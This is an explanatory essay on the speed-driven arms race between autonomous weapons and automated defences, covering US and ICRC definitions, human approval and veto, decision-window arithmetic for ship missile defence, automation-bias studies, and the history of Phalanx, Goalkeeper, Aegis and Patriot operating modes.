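# The arms race in reaction speed between autonomous weapons and automated defences

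## What an autonomous weapon is, and the argument from speed

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Such weapons are older than the current interest in artificial intelligence. For decades, navies have carried guns that can find, track and shoot at an incoming missile while the crew only watches, and since the early 1990s Israel has had a drone that hunts enemy radars by itself.

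One of the main worries about autonomous weapons is speed. If missiles or drones arrive faster than a person can assess and counter them, the defender has a strong reason to let a machine decide when to fire. An adversary facing these automated defences may then automate too, and the first side may respond in turn, until people no longer make the decisions that matter. To state this argument from speed properly, we need to know what happens when a weapon is used, where in that process a person can act, and which weapons count as autonomous.

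### One engagement, step by step

An engagement is one sequence of detecting, identifying, tracking, deciding on and firing at a target. The military calls this the "detect-to-engage" sequence, or "kill chain", according to CNAS (2021), a think tank in Washington. Suppose a missile is flying towards a warship that has a radar and a gun.

Before a missile appears, the captain decides whether to switch the system on, which directions it should cover, and what speed and heading make an object a threat. When the radar detects an object, software compares its speed, height and course with stored patterns to identify it. An operator who knows that a friendly aircraft is due can correct the machine at this point. The radar then tracks the object, measuring it repeatedly so that the computer can predict where it will be. If there are several objects, the software may also rank them. A person can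 add little to the tracking or ranking.

After that comes the decision to shoot at this particular object. The system may wait for an operator to say yes, or it may go ahead unless the operator says no. Finally the gun fires. The operator can still order it to stop, although nobody can call back the shells already in the air. (Some missiles have a data link through which an operator can redirect or abort them in flight.)

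A human decision point is any step at which a person can change what the weapon does, including choices made beforehand. Engineers can automate most of the steps and still leave the important decision to a person. Software that draws an operator's attention to a target, or steers a missile over the last stretch, does not by itself make a weapon autonomous. According to CNAS, the US military eventually fielded weapons that combined automation of all these functions, including munitions that complete an attack on their own once a person has fired them.

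### Two definitions

The most influential definition comes from an internal policy of the US military, Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) to replace a 2012 version. It counts a weapon as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, the weapon can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". DefenseScoop, in *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), quoted the rest of the definition, which explicitly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. A gun that fires by itself is therefore autonomous even if a sailor stands ready to switch it off. The 2012 version used the phrase "human operator", but Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the new directive defines an operator as a person, so dropping "human" makes little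 difference.

The directive also has a category for semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The line between the two categories depends on who picks the target. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs members of the US Congress, notes that the American categories in general do not depend on how sophisticated a weapon is, so a crude device can count as autonomous when a very sophisticated one does not.

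The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, uses nearly the same core phrase. It says that autonomous weapons, once activated, can "select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention" (ICRC, 2026). It explains that something in the surroundings triggers the strike by matching a generalised target profile, such as a certain shape or heat signature, so the user cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when or where.

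The Pentagon asks whether an operator selected the target. The ICRC also asks how much the person who activated the weapon could know about what it would do. The Pentagon uses its definition to determine which weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, while the ICRC wants its definition for a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. No definition has international agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service.

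The American wording may change, because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. No revised text had appeared in public by early December. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, want the update to cover software as well as munitions. They argue that a program that gathers the sensor feeds, assigns the targets and determines when to strike is selecting and engaging targets in the directive's sense, whatever drone carries the explosive.

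### Five test cases

A landmine explodes when someone steps on it or drives over it. Nobody chooses the victim at the time, and the person who laid the mine does not know who it will be. Under the ICRC's definition, a landmine appears to be a very simple autonomous weapon, with weight as its target profile. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not apply to mines.

A pilot using a typical homing missile picks out an enemy aircraft, locks on and fires, and the missile's sensor follows that aircraft until impact. Both definitions exclude this missile because a person chose the target. The definitions are harder to apply when the operator chooses a group. The American examples of a "specific target group" include a particular formation of enemy tanks. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published by Just Security, describes a hypothetical drone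 swarm sent against a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not settle whether the drones may then search for tanks that presumably belonged to the formation. Under the ICRC's approach, the swarm already looks autonomous because the commander no longer knows which vehicles it will hit or where.

A ship's automatic gun is the easiest case, at least when its crew has set it to fire by itself. It is autonomous under both definitions because it selects and engages targets, and it is "operator-supervised" in the Pentagon's terms because a sailor stands by to switch it off. The directive exempts supervised weapons that defend ships or bases in this way from its senior review. If the crew sets the gun to wait for permission before firing, the same gun is a semi-autonomous weapon.

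Some piloted drones lock on to a target for the last seconds of flight. Just Security describes early versions of the American Switchblade 600, whose operators flew it for most of the mission and gave up control only at the final dive. Its guidance could pursue the chosen target even after the radio link failed. The drone is semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. Once the dive begins, however, the operator can no longer change their mind, for instance if a civilian walks into view.

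The Switchblade is also a loitering munition, a drone that can circle over an area and then crash into a target. Whether a loitering munition counts as autonomous depends on the model. Israel's Harpy, from the early 1990s, detects and attacks radar emitters without human approval, and according to Just Security it is arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The Altius, a loitering drone made by the American company Anduril, can carry out the entire mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision on each target.

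The facts are also sometimes disputed. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya that attacked retreating forces without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts therefore called them fully autonomous, but the manufacturer rejects that description. Ukrainian intelligence reported Russia's V2U drone in use in February 2025. It can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator, but Bondar and Mande write that nobody has yet fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, though Russia has come closest.

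People who argue about autonomous weapons can mean different things by the term. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, complained to Breaking Defense (2019) that campaigners for a ban had in mind a weapon that picks its own targets with no human direction or supervision. "The weapon doesn't exist!" Work said, but autonomous weapons as the Pentagon defines them had existed for decades.

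### Approval, veto and full autonomy

As the gun and the Altius show, it is often better to ask what role a person has in a particular shot than how autonomous the machine is.

Under human approval, the weapon fires only if a person says yes to that target. Military writers call this having a human "in the loop". Under a human veto, the weapon fires unless a person stops it in time, and the human is "on the loop". The difference matters when the operator does nothing, perhaps because they are confused or busy with another target, since the weapon then fires under a veto but not under approval. Under full autonomy, or "human out of the loop", nobody is in a position to stop the shot, although people switched the weapon on and wrote the criteria it follows.

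A crew can switch between these arrangements within minutes. It might approve the first shot against an attack, then let the system fire under the crew's supervision as more missiles appear. Users may also operate a weapon differently from how its manufacturer advertises it. Anduril advertised the Altius with an operator "on the loop", but if the company's chief executive is right, users have run it with a human in the loop.

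American policy requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require human approval for every shot. US diplomats explained in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. In June 2026, a Senate committee tried to be more specific. Its draft defence bill would require that operators can supervise a weapon, intervene or shut it down, and take manual control, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A weapon could meet these requirements, which amount to a veto, and still fire without human approval.

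### The argument in five premises

With this vocabulary in place, the argument from speed runs as follows.

1. Attacks are getting faster or more numerous. Numbers matter because of saturation attacks, in which more weapons arrive at once than the defence can handle one by one. Even slow drones leave little time for each decision if enough of them come together.
2. Below some length of time, human approval means being hit. Sensors, computers and the interceptor's own flight all use up seconds. What remains for a person is the decision window, and if it is too short, the attack lands before anyone has said yes.
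3. Defenders therefore automate. They replace approval with a veto, or use an automatic mode, in which the system fires at whatever meets its criteria until someone switches it off.
4. One side's automation gives the other side reason to automate. This is matching automation: a state hands its own decisions to fire to machines because a rival has automated or sped up its own.
5. The process spreads beyond local defence and leaves both sides worse off. It moves from guns that protect a single ship to weapons that go looking for targets, and each side ends up with less human control than it would have chosen if the other had held back.

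If all five are true, people could lose control over much of the fighting in a war without any government having wanted that result.

The premises differ in kind. The first two are about weapons and human reaction times, both of which an engineer could try to measure. The third is about what a defender will do under pressure, and a navy might accept it but reject everything that follows. The fourth is the first to involve a rival's reasoning, and the fifth adds a prediction about where the rivalry leads and a judgement that the outcome is bad for both sides.

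Speed is not the only reason to take people out of an engagement. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who has written widely on these weapons, wrote in Harvard International Review's *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons* that some engagements are too fast for a human, but also that an enemy may cut the link between an aircraft and its controller, so that nobody can approve its targets. A jammed drone may need autonomy even when there is plenty of time to think, so evidence that armies are automating is not enough to show that speed is the cause.

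### Where the argument came from

The parts of the argument came from different people, mostly between 2015 and 2018. On July 28, 2015, researchers released an open letter at a major AI conference, calling for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The Future of Life Institute (2015), the nonprofit that hosted the letter, counted 20,171 signatures, 2,981 of them from researchers in AI and robotics. In the text printed by The Conversation in *We must stop killer robots before they are built*, the signatories warned that if any major military power pressed ahead, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable" and autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". This is close to the fourth and fifth premises, but it has little to do with reaction speed. The signatories feared that the weapons would become cheap and common.

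While still deputy defence secretary, Work told an audience at a Washington Post event that the United States would not give machines lethal authority, with an exception, reported by the Daily Herald, for "things that go faster than human reaction time, like cyber or electronic warfare". He also thought that authoritarian governments might find autonomous weapons more attractive, since these would let a handful of leaders act without relying on their troops. That possibility leads to his best-known question in this debate, which is what the United States should do if its competitors "go to Terminators" and the machines make bad decisions but make them faster. Scharre took up the question on the 80,000 Hours podcast and described the pressure on the slower side: "They have to go faster to keep up."

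Scharre gave the argument its best-known form. A chapter of his book *Army of None* (2018) is subtitled "An Arms Race in Speed", and in Foreign Policy (2018) he compared future battlefields to stock markets, where trading programs react to one another within microseconds and have caused prices to crash in minutes. Regulators can halt trading when that happens, but armies at war have no such regulator, so Scharre feared a "flash war", in which automated forces escalate a conflict before leaders can intervene. He has since denied, in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), that there is an AI arms race, but he still counts faster warfare and the loss of human control among the risks of military competition.

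## Why faster attacks leave less room for human decisions

A warship facing a low-flying missile is a good test of the first two premises, that attacks are getting faster or more numerous and that waiting for human approval can mean being hit. The curve of the Earth limits how far away the ship can detect the missile, and the time left to respond depends mostly on that distance and the missile's speed.

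### Calculating the decision window

The length of the decision window follows from a simple formula:

Decision window = (detection distance − distance of the last useful intercept) ÷ attacker's speed − machine time − interceptor flight time

The last useful intercept is the closest point to the ship at which shooting the missile down still protects the ship. If the missile is shot down any closer, its debris may still hit the ship. Machine time is the time the sensors, computers and launcher need.

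Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so a ship's radar cannot detect a missile still below the horizon. The distance to the radar horizon in kilometres is about 4.12 × (√antenna height + √target height), with both heights in metres. The 4.12 comes from using an Earth radius of 6,371 km in the full formula, given in RF Essentials' *How do I calculate the radar horizon for a surface-based radar*. That formula multiplies the radius by 4/3 because the atmosphere bends the beam slightly downwards.

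If the ship's antenna is 20 metres above the water and the missile flies at 5 metres, the radar can detect the missile at 27.6 km at best. If the last useful intercept is at 5 km, the missile has 22.6 km to cross after detection. The time it takes to cross that distance has to cover an assumed 10 seconds of machine time and about 5.6 seconds for an interceptor to fly 5 km at 900 metres per second.

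A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, takes about 75 seconds to cross the 22.6 km. The machines take 15.6 of those seconds, which leaves a person about 60 seconds to decide. At 900 metres per second, the crossing takes 25 seconds and the person has under 10. Tripling the missile's speed cuts the person's time to about a sixth because the machines still take 15.6 seconds. At about 1,450 metres per second, the whole crossing takes 15.6 seconds, so the person has no time to decide.

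These inputs are realistic. RANE's *The Supersonic Anti-Ship Missile Threat* (2008) describes a late Soviet design, the "Sizzler", whose final stage flies some 20 feet above the sea and covers the last 10 miles in just over 20 seconds. That is close to the speed of the faster missile in the example. Boord and Hoffman's *Missile Defense Problem* also uses 10 seconds of machine time in a textbook calculation, and the National Academies' *Review and Evaluation of the Air Force Hypersonic Technology Program* (1998) assumed 8 seconds for a hypothetical surface-to-air missile system. Engineers often measure reaction time from detection to launch, so these figures may already include an operator's decision. If they do, the example somewhat understates the time left for a human to decide.

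The detection distance matters more. Near a coast, radar echoes from land can hide a small missile well after it crosses the horizon. If the ship first detects the faster missile at 20 km, the window falls from 9.5 seconds to about 1 second.

The defender can also gain time. A supersonic missile is hot, and Ousborne (1993), in *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats*, expected that an infrared sensor watching the horizon would sometimes detect one at nearly twice the range of the radars then in service. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (1995) similarly noted that a very fast missile is unlikely to be stealthy. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres would have a horizon of about 235 km against the same missile. Even at 900 metres per second, the missile would take four minutes to cover that distance, which gives the ship time to respond provided that the radar can distinguish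 the missile from the waves and the ship can fire on the aircraft's data.

Faster defences can also give operators more time to decide. Ousborne, an engineer at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, described planned ship defences that would halve the reaction time of the most advanced systems of the day. In the example, cutting the machine time by five seconds gives the operator five more seconds to think. Automating the sensing and computing can make it easier to keep human approval, as long as nobody uses the saved time for something else.

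### Speed and numbers

The top speed of anti-ship missiles has risen. Isegoria's *They both fly low and move fast* quotes a US Navy statement that low-flying hypersonic missiles give as little as 10 seconds of warning between the radar horizon and impact. The machines in the example would need more than 10 seconds.

But the National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) explains that supersonic flight shortens a cruise missile's range, and that flying low, where the missile is harder to detect, uses more fuel. Slower weapons therefore remain attractive, especially if an attacker can afford many of them. The first premise holds only because it covers attacks that are "faster or more numerous", and speed and numbers cause different problems.

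If eight missiles appear at once and an operator needs five seconds to approve each target, approving all eight takes 40 seconds. That fits within the 60-second window but not the one of under 10 seconds. The table applies the same assumptions to other speeds.

| Attacker's speed (metres per second) | Time to cross 22.6 km | Decision window | Targets one operator can approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 452 s | 436 s | 87 |
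| 300 | 75 s | 60 s | 11 |
| 600 | 38 s | 22 s | 4 |
| 900 | 25 s | 9.5 s | 1 |
| 1,450 | 15.6 s | none | none |

A dozen slow missiles could overwhelm a single operator who must approve each interception, and so could two fast ones. A navy could deal with the slow missiles by adding a second operator, which would double the number of interceptions approved in the same time. More operators would not help against even one missile that arrives too fast for a person to approve an interception.

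Ousborne noted that French and Swedish manufacturers were promoting missiles that could arrive almost simultaneously by adjusting their thrust or taking different routes. Such attacks strain a ship's defensive systems as well as its crew, because many ships could guide interceptors against only a few targets at a time. Automating the crew's decisions does not save a ship when this limit is the bottleneck.

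A rocket fired at an armoured vehicle from 100 metres away, travelling at 300 metres per second, arrives in a third of a second. The slower missile travelled at the same speed but gave the ship's operator a minute. The short distance makes human approval impossible. Scharre gives this example in his interview with Harvard International Review, where he says that the systems that shoot down such rockets leave no time for a human in the loop. The second premise is plainly true for this kind of point defence, and better radar or training will not change that.

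### How quickly people can respond

The simplest response is to press a button when a light comes on. Studies cited in *Diurnal Variation in Visual Simple Reaction Time between and within Genders* found that this takes between 231 and 397 milliseconds. Francis Galton measured less than 190 milliseconds in young people in the nineteenth century, and *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) attributes part of the difference to delays in modern computer equipment. In any case, a soldier who did nothing but wait for the rocket would press the button at about the moment it hit.

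According to Hick's law, a classic finding in psychology, the time people take to choose grows with the logarithm of the number of options. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* notes that some researchers have found that this effect disappears in well-trained people. That is one reason to drill a crew, though drill helps most when the operator already knows how to respond to each signal.

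Operators need time just to take in the situation. In *Aging and Visual Counting*, adults up to the age of 60 took less than half a second to say how many dots they saw when there were one to three, but about two seconds when there were eight. For an operator facing eight fast missiles, counting them would use a fifth of the window. Picking one out also takes time. In the more cluttered virtual scenes in *Ageing modulates the effects of scene complexity on visual search*, young adults took 0.84 to 0.97 seconds to select the correct object after they had started looking at it, and older adults took 1.29 to 1.61 seconds.

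The time needed to check an alarm depends on what there is to check, so there is no comparable figure for it. If the answer is on the screen, a few seconds may be enough. If the operator has to radio an unidentified aircraft and wait for a reply, even a minute may be too short. The five seconds in the example are enough for a practised operator to look at a target and say yes, but not to investigate. Against eight slow missiles, the operator would have about 20 seconds to spare and could perhaps look into one doubtful case.

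### The order in which decision points disappear

As the time to respond shrinks, operators tend to lose the chance to approve targets individually before they lose the chance to approve them as a group. With 60 seconds and eight apparent missiles, an operator can approve each target. With 9.5 seconds, the operator can still approve all eight together, but if one is an airliner, has to notice that without examining each target separately.

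When a target approaches faster than about 1,100 metres per second, the crew has less than five seconds to decide, which is too short for even a single approval. The crew can then fall back on a veto, so the defence fires unless the operator stops it before time runs out. This shifts the risk of an undecided operator from the ship to anyone in the approaching aircraft.

When an attack leaves no time for a person to react, even a veto before launch is useless. The captain can still choose the mode, for example by switching to automatic when an attack seems likely and back when a passenger flight is due. If nobody will be watching the weapon, people can only set limits in advance, such as where it may fire, when it is active and what kinds of target it may attack.

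Each of these steps moves the last human decision earlier, from seconds before the shot to minutes or hours before it. Ousborne described this change as a design goal in 1993. He wanted operators to manage their weapons through "preestablished doctrine" rather than try to react to the threat in real time.

A captain who expects a saturation attack may go directly from approving every target to automatic mode, skipping the steps in between. Choosing a mode in advance still leaves room for a veto if the attack turns out to be slow.

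Scharre's other reason for taking people out of an engagement is the loss of radio contact, which does not depend on the speed of the attack. A slower missile would give a ship's operator time to decide, but the pilot of a jammed drone could not intervene however slowly the target moved. A slow link falls between these cases because its delay, like any other, reduces the time left for a decision.

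### Experiments on automation bias

Even ample time to decide is of little use if the operator accepts the machine's recommendation without adequate checking. This tendency, called automation bias, would make human approval a formality. The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice from a machine.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

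In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) then gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. Even in practice rounds with no time limit, the public was right only 52% of the time and the cadets 77%. In the experiment, they had 10 or 7 seconds, about as long as the window for the faster missile. They gave an answer, received advice that might be wrong, and could then change their minds.

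In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9%. These percentages are of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed its advice an estimated 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested.

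Both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of trials, which Kahn and colleagues count as algorithm aversion. That probably exaggerates how much people distrusted the AI. The analysis includes 516 cadet trials, about as many as one would expect from all the easier rounds with AI advice, so these seem to include cadets who were right from the start and had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

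The cadets may also be unusual. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Defense One (2026) that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". And the public took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets did.

A larger experiment had similar results. Researchers built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, who ran the study with two colleagues, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily on the word of human intelligence officers than on that of the AI, especially when many civilians might die. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no automation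 bias, though Shereshevsky warns against relying too heavily on a single study. The Australian Army Research Centre observed people making decisions about lethal force in realistic simulations and concluded that they may not consider an AI's data at all.

So the common assumption that soldiers will simply defer to the machine looks too strong, but this does not show that a human veto is safe. In the aircraft experiment, people decided before they received any advice, and their own answer stood if they then did nothing, whereas doing nothing under a veto lets the machine's choice stand. The experiment could not measure the errors that matter most for a veto, which Kahn and colleagues call errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert.

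The consequences of saying no are different as well. An officer who rejects a proposed air strike can usually ask for more intelligence, whereas an operator who stops the ship's gun may be dead in half a minute. Defensive systems are also right most of the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research finding that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with erratic ones. Military accidents have involved both too much and too little trust in automation. Horowitz and Kahn blame the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 partly on crews' habit of defaulting to automated settings, while Kahn and colleagues write that the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected a correct identification in 1988.

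The problem gets worse when one person supervises many weapons. An operator who checks ten guns in turn, for five seconds each, returns to the same gun every 50 seconds, so a mistaken engagement that lasts 10 seconds will usually begin and end while they are looking elsewhere. The machine could alert the operator to doubtful cases, but the operator would then rely on it to detect when it might be wrong. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines accidents with Tesla's Autopilot, airliners and air defences, and warns that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users into obvious errors.

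### When a veto is real

A ship's system might select a target and fire three seconds later unless the operator presses a button. The operator needs about a third of a second to notice the warning and roughly another second to find the target on the screen and respond, which leaves less than two seconds for judgement.

A three-second veto can catch a mistake that the operator was half expecting. An operator who has been following a friendly helicopter for ten minutes has already done the thinking, and can press the button as soon as the system selects it as a target. The veto is close to worthless against surprises. If an unknown aircraft has just come over the horizon, the operator has only the data on the screen, which the machine has already used, and three seconds is too short to find out anything new. If eight countdowns start together, the operator may not have time to veto even the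 attack on the helicopter.

Stopping the gun is also dangerous. Suppose that an incoming missile would certainly hit the ship, and that the operator considers losing the ship as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft. The operator should then stop the gun only if the target seems more likely to be friendly than hostile. If the machine is usually right, three seconds will rarely be enough to reach that conclusion. Operators who never use their veto are therefore not necessarily lazy or biased, and a long record without vetoes does not prove that the veto is a sham. A more informative test would be to feed false targets into an exercise and count how many times the crew correctly stops the gun, and how many genuine missiles it lets through by mistake.

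The same question arises when people review lists of targets. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that a reviewer who cannot go through all the intelligence can still do a sanity check and catch errors that a machine would make but a person would not, though the reviewer cannot verify the machine's reasoning. If even a sanity check is impossible, the article recommends slowing the system down or narrowing its task until review is possible, or else admitting that the decision is effectively autonomous. Requiring an approval that nobody has time to think about still slows the weapon down, but doesn't provide the safety that was supposed to justify the delay.

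The article's main example is Lavender, a program that the Israeli military used in Gaza to identify suspected militants. It cites press reports that officers under pressure approved targets they could not meaningfully verify. But Kahn and colleagues think early reports that officers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the results reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders had agreed to accept. If so, the most important human decision was how much uncertainty to accept, and commanders made it well before anyone looked at a particular name.

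### Decisions that move earlier

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay have turned this observation into a general objection to the idea that AI pushes people out of war. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a dot on the radar is a missile. Judgement means determining what matters and how much, such as how much risk to an airliner is acceptable to protect the ship. They argue that by making prediction easier, AI increases the demand for human judgement, just as people buy more butter when bread gets cheaper.

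Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that machines can replace people in some tasks. If someone can state precisely in advance what to do in each situation, one act of judgement can cover many cases, and power tends to move to the top of the organisation. If the situations vary too much to specify in advance, somebody has to exercise judgement each time. They expect automation to work best when data are plentiful and the goal is clear, as in logistics. When the goal is clear but the data are poor, they expect targeting errors. In their view, war mostly combines poor data with difficult judgements, so they expect people to become more important. They developed the argument further in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), and Lindsay repeated it in an article for Georgia Tech (2026) after the United States used AI to help select targets in Iran.

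This does not refute the second premise. An incoming missile is close to Goldfarb and Lindsay's best case for automation, because the goal of protecting the ship is clear and, on the open ocean, almost anything that flies low and fast towards it is hostile. Ousborne warned that near a busy coast, commercial flights and merchant shipping make it hard to tell hostile, neutral and friendly objects apart. The goal is still clear there but the data are worse, and Goldfarb and Lindsay expect a machine to shoot at the wrong thing in such conditions. Their argument does show that even without an operator in the last ten seconds, people still have plenty to decide, including whether to switch on the gun's automatic mode in those waters.

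When a captain sets the firing criteria in advance and nobody judges each target as it appears, the decision cannot take account of new information. A captain who sets the criteria at noon does not know that an airliner will stray off course at three, but an operator with a minute to spare might have found out. Mistakes also become less independent. If eight operators each judge one target, one may make a mistake while the others do not, but a badly chosen speed limit in the software will misclassify every aircraft that exceeds it.

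Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. The Cipher Brief's article argues that if the person at the screen cannot really evaluate the decision, more of the blame for a mistake belongs to the developers, testers and commanders who decided what the system was allowed to do. That seems right, but they made those choices without seeing the case that went wrong. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that human judgement can become a procedure when recommendations come too quickly for people to question.

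Shereshevsky worries more about the number of targets than about automation bias. The laws of war permit armies to attack lawful targets but do not require them to, and in the past many survived because nobody had the time to find them. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts might identify a hundred targets in a year and an AI system fifty in a day. Even if every strike were lawful, the destruction could be far greater than before.

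In that situation, however, no missile is on its way, so the second premise does not apply. Some targets move or hide, so delay can be a military disadvantage, but the commander largely chooses the pace, unlike the ship's captain, who has only 9.5 seconds. A commander with fifty new targets a day can attack fewer of them and spend an hour on each.

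## How missile defence came to fire automatically

The third premise is that defenders automate because they would be hit if they waited for human approval. Ship defence is the best historical evidence for this. In the 1970s, navies built guns that fire by themselves, and they have used them ever since. But crews don't always switch the automatic mode on. An American frigate's automatic gun was on standby when two missiles hit the ship in 1987.

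### From the Eilat to the Sheffield

On October 21, 1967, Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat off Port Said with Soviet Styx missiles, killing 47 of its crew. This was the first time a ship had been sunk by guided missiles fired from other ships.

The crew's reaction speed probably mattered less than the ship's ability to hit the missile. The Styx flew slightly below the speed of sound at a height of 100 metres or more, so a radar 20 metres above the water could in principle have detected it about 60 km away. But the Eilat dated from the Second World War, and its gunners had little hope of hitting such a small, fast target. A gun has to aim at where the missile will be when the shells arrive, and keep correcting that aim. Navies therefore had good reason to automate tracking and aiming, even if a person still gave the order to fire.

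General Dynamics, an American arms company, designed the Phalanx gun in 1969. The US Navy tried a prototype at sea in 1973, found it unreliable and approved production only in 1978. In 1980 the carrier Coral Sea became the first ship with a full set of the guns. The Dutch company Signaal had started work on a similar gun, Goalkeeper, and demonstrated a prototype in 1979.

The navy also worried about saturation attacks, in which Soviet bombers, ships and submarines could fire dozens of missiles at an aircraft carrier and its escorts. To counter them it developed Aegis, which entered service on the cruiser Ticonderoga in 1983. Aegis combines a radar that can track more than 100 objects with computers that rank them and help guide several interceptors at once. It can protect a group of ships and intercept missiles much further away than Phalanx, which defends one ship at very short range.

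On May 4, 1982, two Argentine aircraft each fired an Exocet, a missile that flies only a few metres above the waves. One hit the British destroyer Sheffield, which had neither system, and killed 20 people. The Royal Navy's board of inquiry found that the officer in charge of air defence had left the operations room, and that the crew did not fire chaff, clouds of metal strips that can confuse a missile's radar. A gun in automatic mode might have made up for this lack of readiness. The Royal Navy bought Phalanx that summer and later added Goalkeeper.

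### How Phalanx fires

Phalanx is a six-barrelled gun with its own radars and computer on a single rotating mount. It needs little from the ship except electricity and cooling water, so it can keep working after the ship's main sensors have failed.

One radar antenna searches for approaching objects and measures their distance, speed, height and course. The computer then discards anything that is moving away from the ship or could no longer turn sharply enough to hit it. It also discards objects whose speed is outside a set range, which the operator can adjust within limits. Phalanx does not check for the radio signals that identify friendly aircraft, so if one meets the criteria, the crew has to keep the gun from firing.

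When an object passes the tests, the mount turns to face it, and a second, more precise antenna takes over at about 8 km. At about 2 km, the gun either opens fire or shows the operator a recommendation to fire, depending on how the crew has set it. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second takes 20 seconds to cover those 6 km, and one at 900 metres per second takes less than 7. An operator who starts thinking only when the recommendation appears has about two seconds before the faster missile reaches the ship.

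Current models fire 75 rounds per second. The radar tracks both the rounds and the target, and the computer uses the gap between them to correct the aim. An engagement typically takes at least 100 rounds, so a full magazine of 1,550 covers at most about 15 targets. Once the target no longer meets the criteria, the gun stops firing and the system resumes its search.

An automatic gun can also fail to stop firing when it should. In an exercise on October 13, 1989, the Phalanx on the USS El Paso hit a target drone and then fired at it again as it fell towards the sea. Rounds struck the bridge of another American ship, the Iwo Jima, and killed an officer. The falling drone still met the gun's criteria for a threat, which did not include whether a ship was behind it. Even a successful interception can be deadly if it happens too close to the ship. In 1983, debris from a drone that the USS Antrim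 had shot down bounced off the water into the ship, where it started a fire and killed a civilian instructor.

Goalkeeper works in much the same way, but fires heavier 30-millimetre rounds and can recognise friendly identification signals. It reportedly destroys a missile flying at twice the speed of sound 5.5 seconds after detecting it. The gun opens fire when the missile is 1,500 metres away and should destroy it before it comes within 300 metres, so it fires for less than two seconds.

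### What each operating mode leaves to the crew

Aegis and Patriot, the US Army's main long-range air defence system, fire guided missiles at targets much further away, so their crews often have more time. Both have several operating modes. Scharre's *Army of None* describes four for Aegis, including Auto SM, which requires human approval despite its name.

| System and mode | What the machine does | What the crew does |
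|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, manual firing | Finds and tracks the target, recommends firing | Approves the shot |
| Phalanx, automatic | Also fires | Can stop the gun |
| Aegis, Manual | Tracks and displays targets | Chooses a target and directs the engagement |
| Aegis, Semi-Auto | Performs some steps of the engagement | Approves the shot |
| Aegis, Auto SM | Performs more of the steps, to save time | Approves the shot |
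| Aegis, Auto-Special | Fires at whatever meets the crew's criteria | Can veto the shot |
| Patriot, semi-automatic | Identifies and ranks targets | Approves the shot |
| Patriot, automatic | Also fires | Can veto the shot |

Aegis crews write the criteria in advance as "doctrine statements", which might cover only fast objects that approach at low altitude from a particular direction. Crews can apply different rules to different threats at the same time, so an unidentified aircraft might need an operator's approval while a sea-skimming missile does not. A separate switch can block all launches.

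Most of these modes require human approval. Auto SM is an example of the time-saving automation described in the previous section. The navy could have made Auto-Special the only mode, but it kept the others, evidently because it expected situations in which a captain would prefer to wait.

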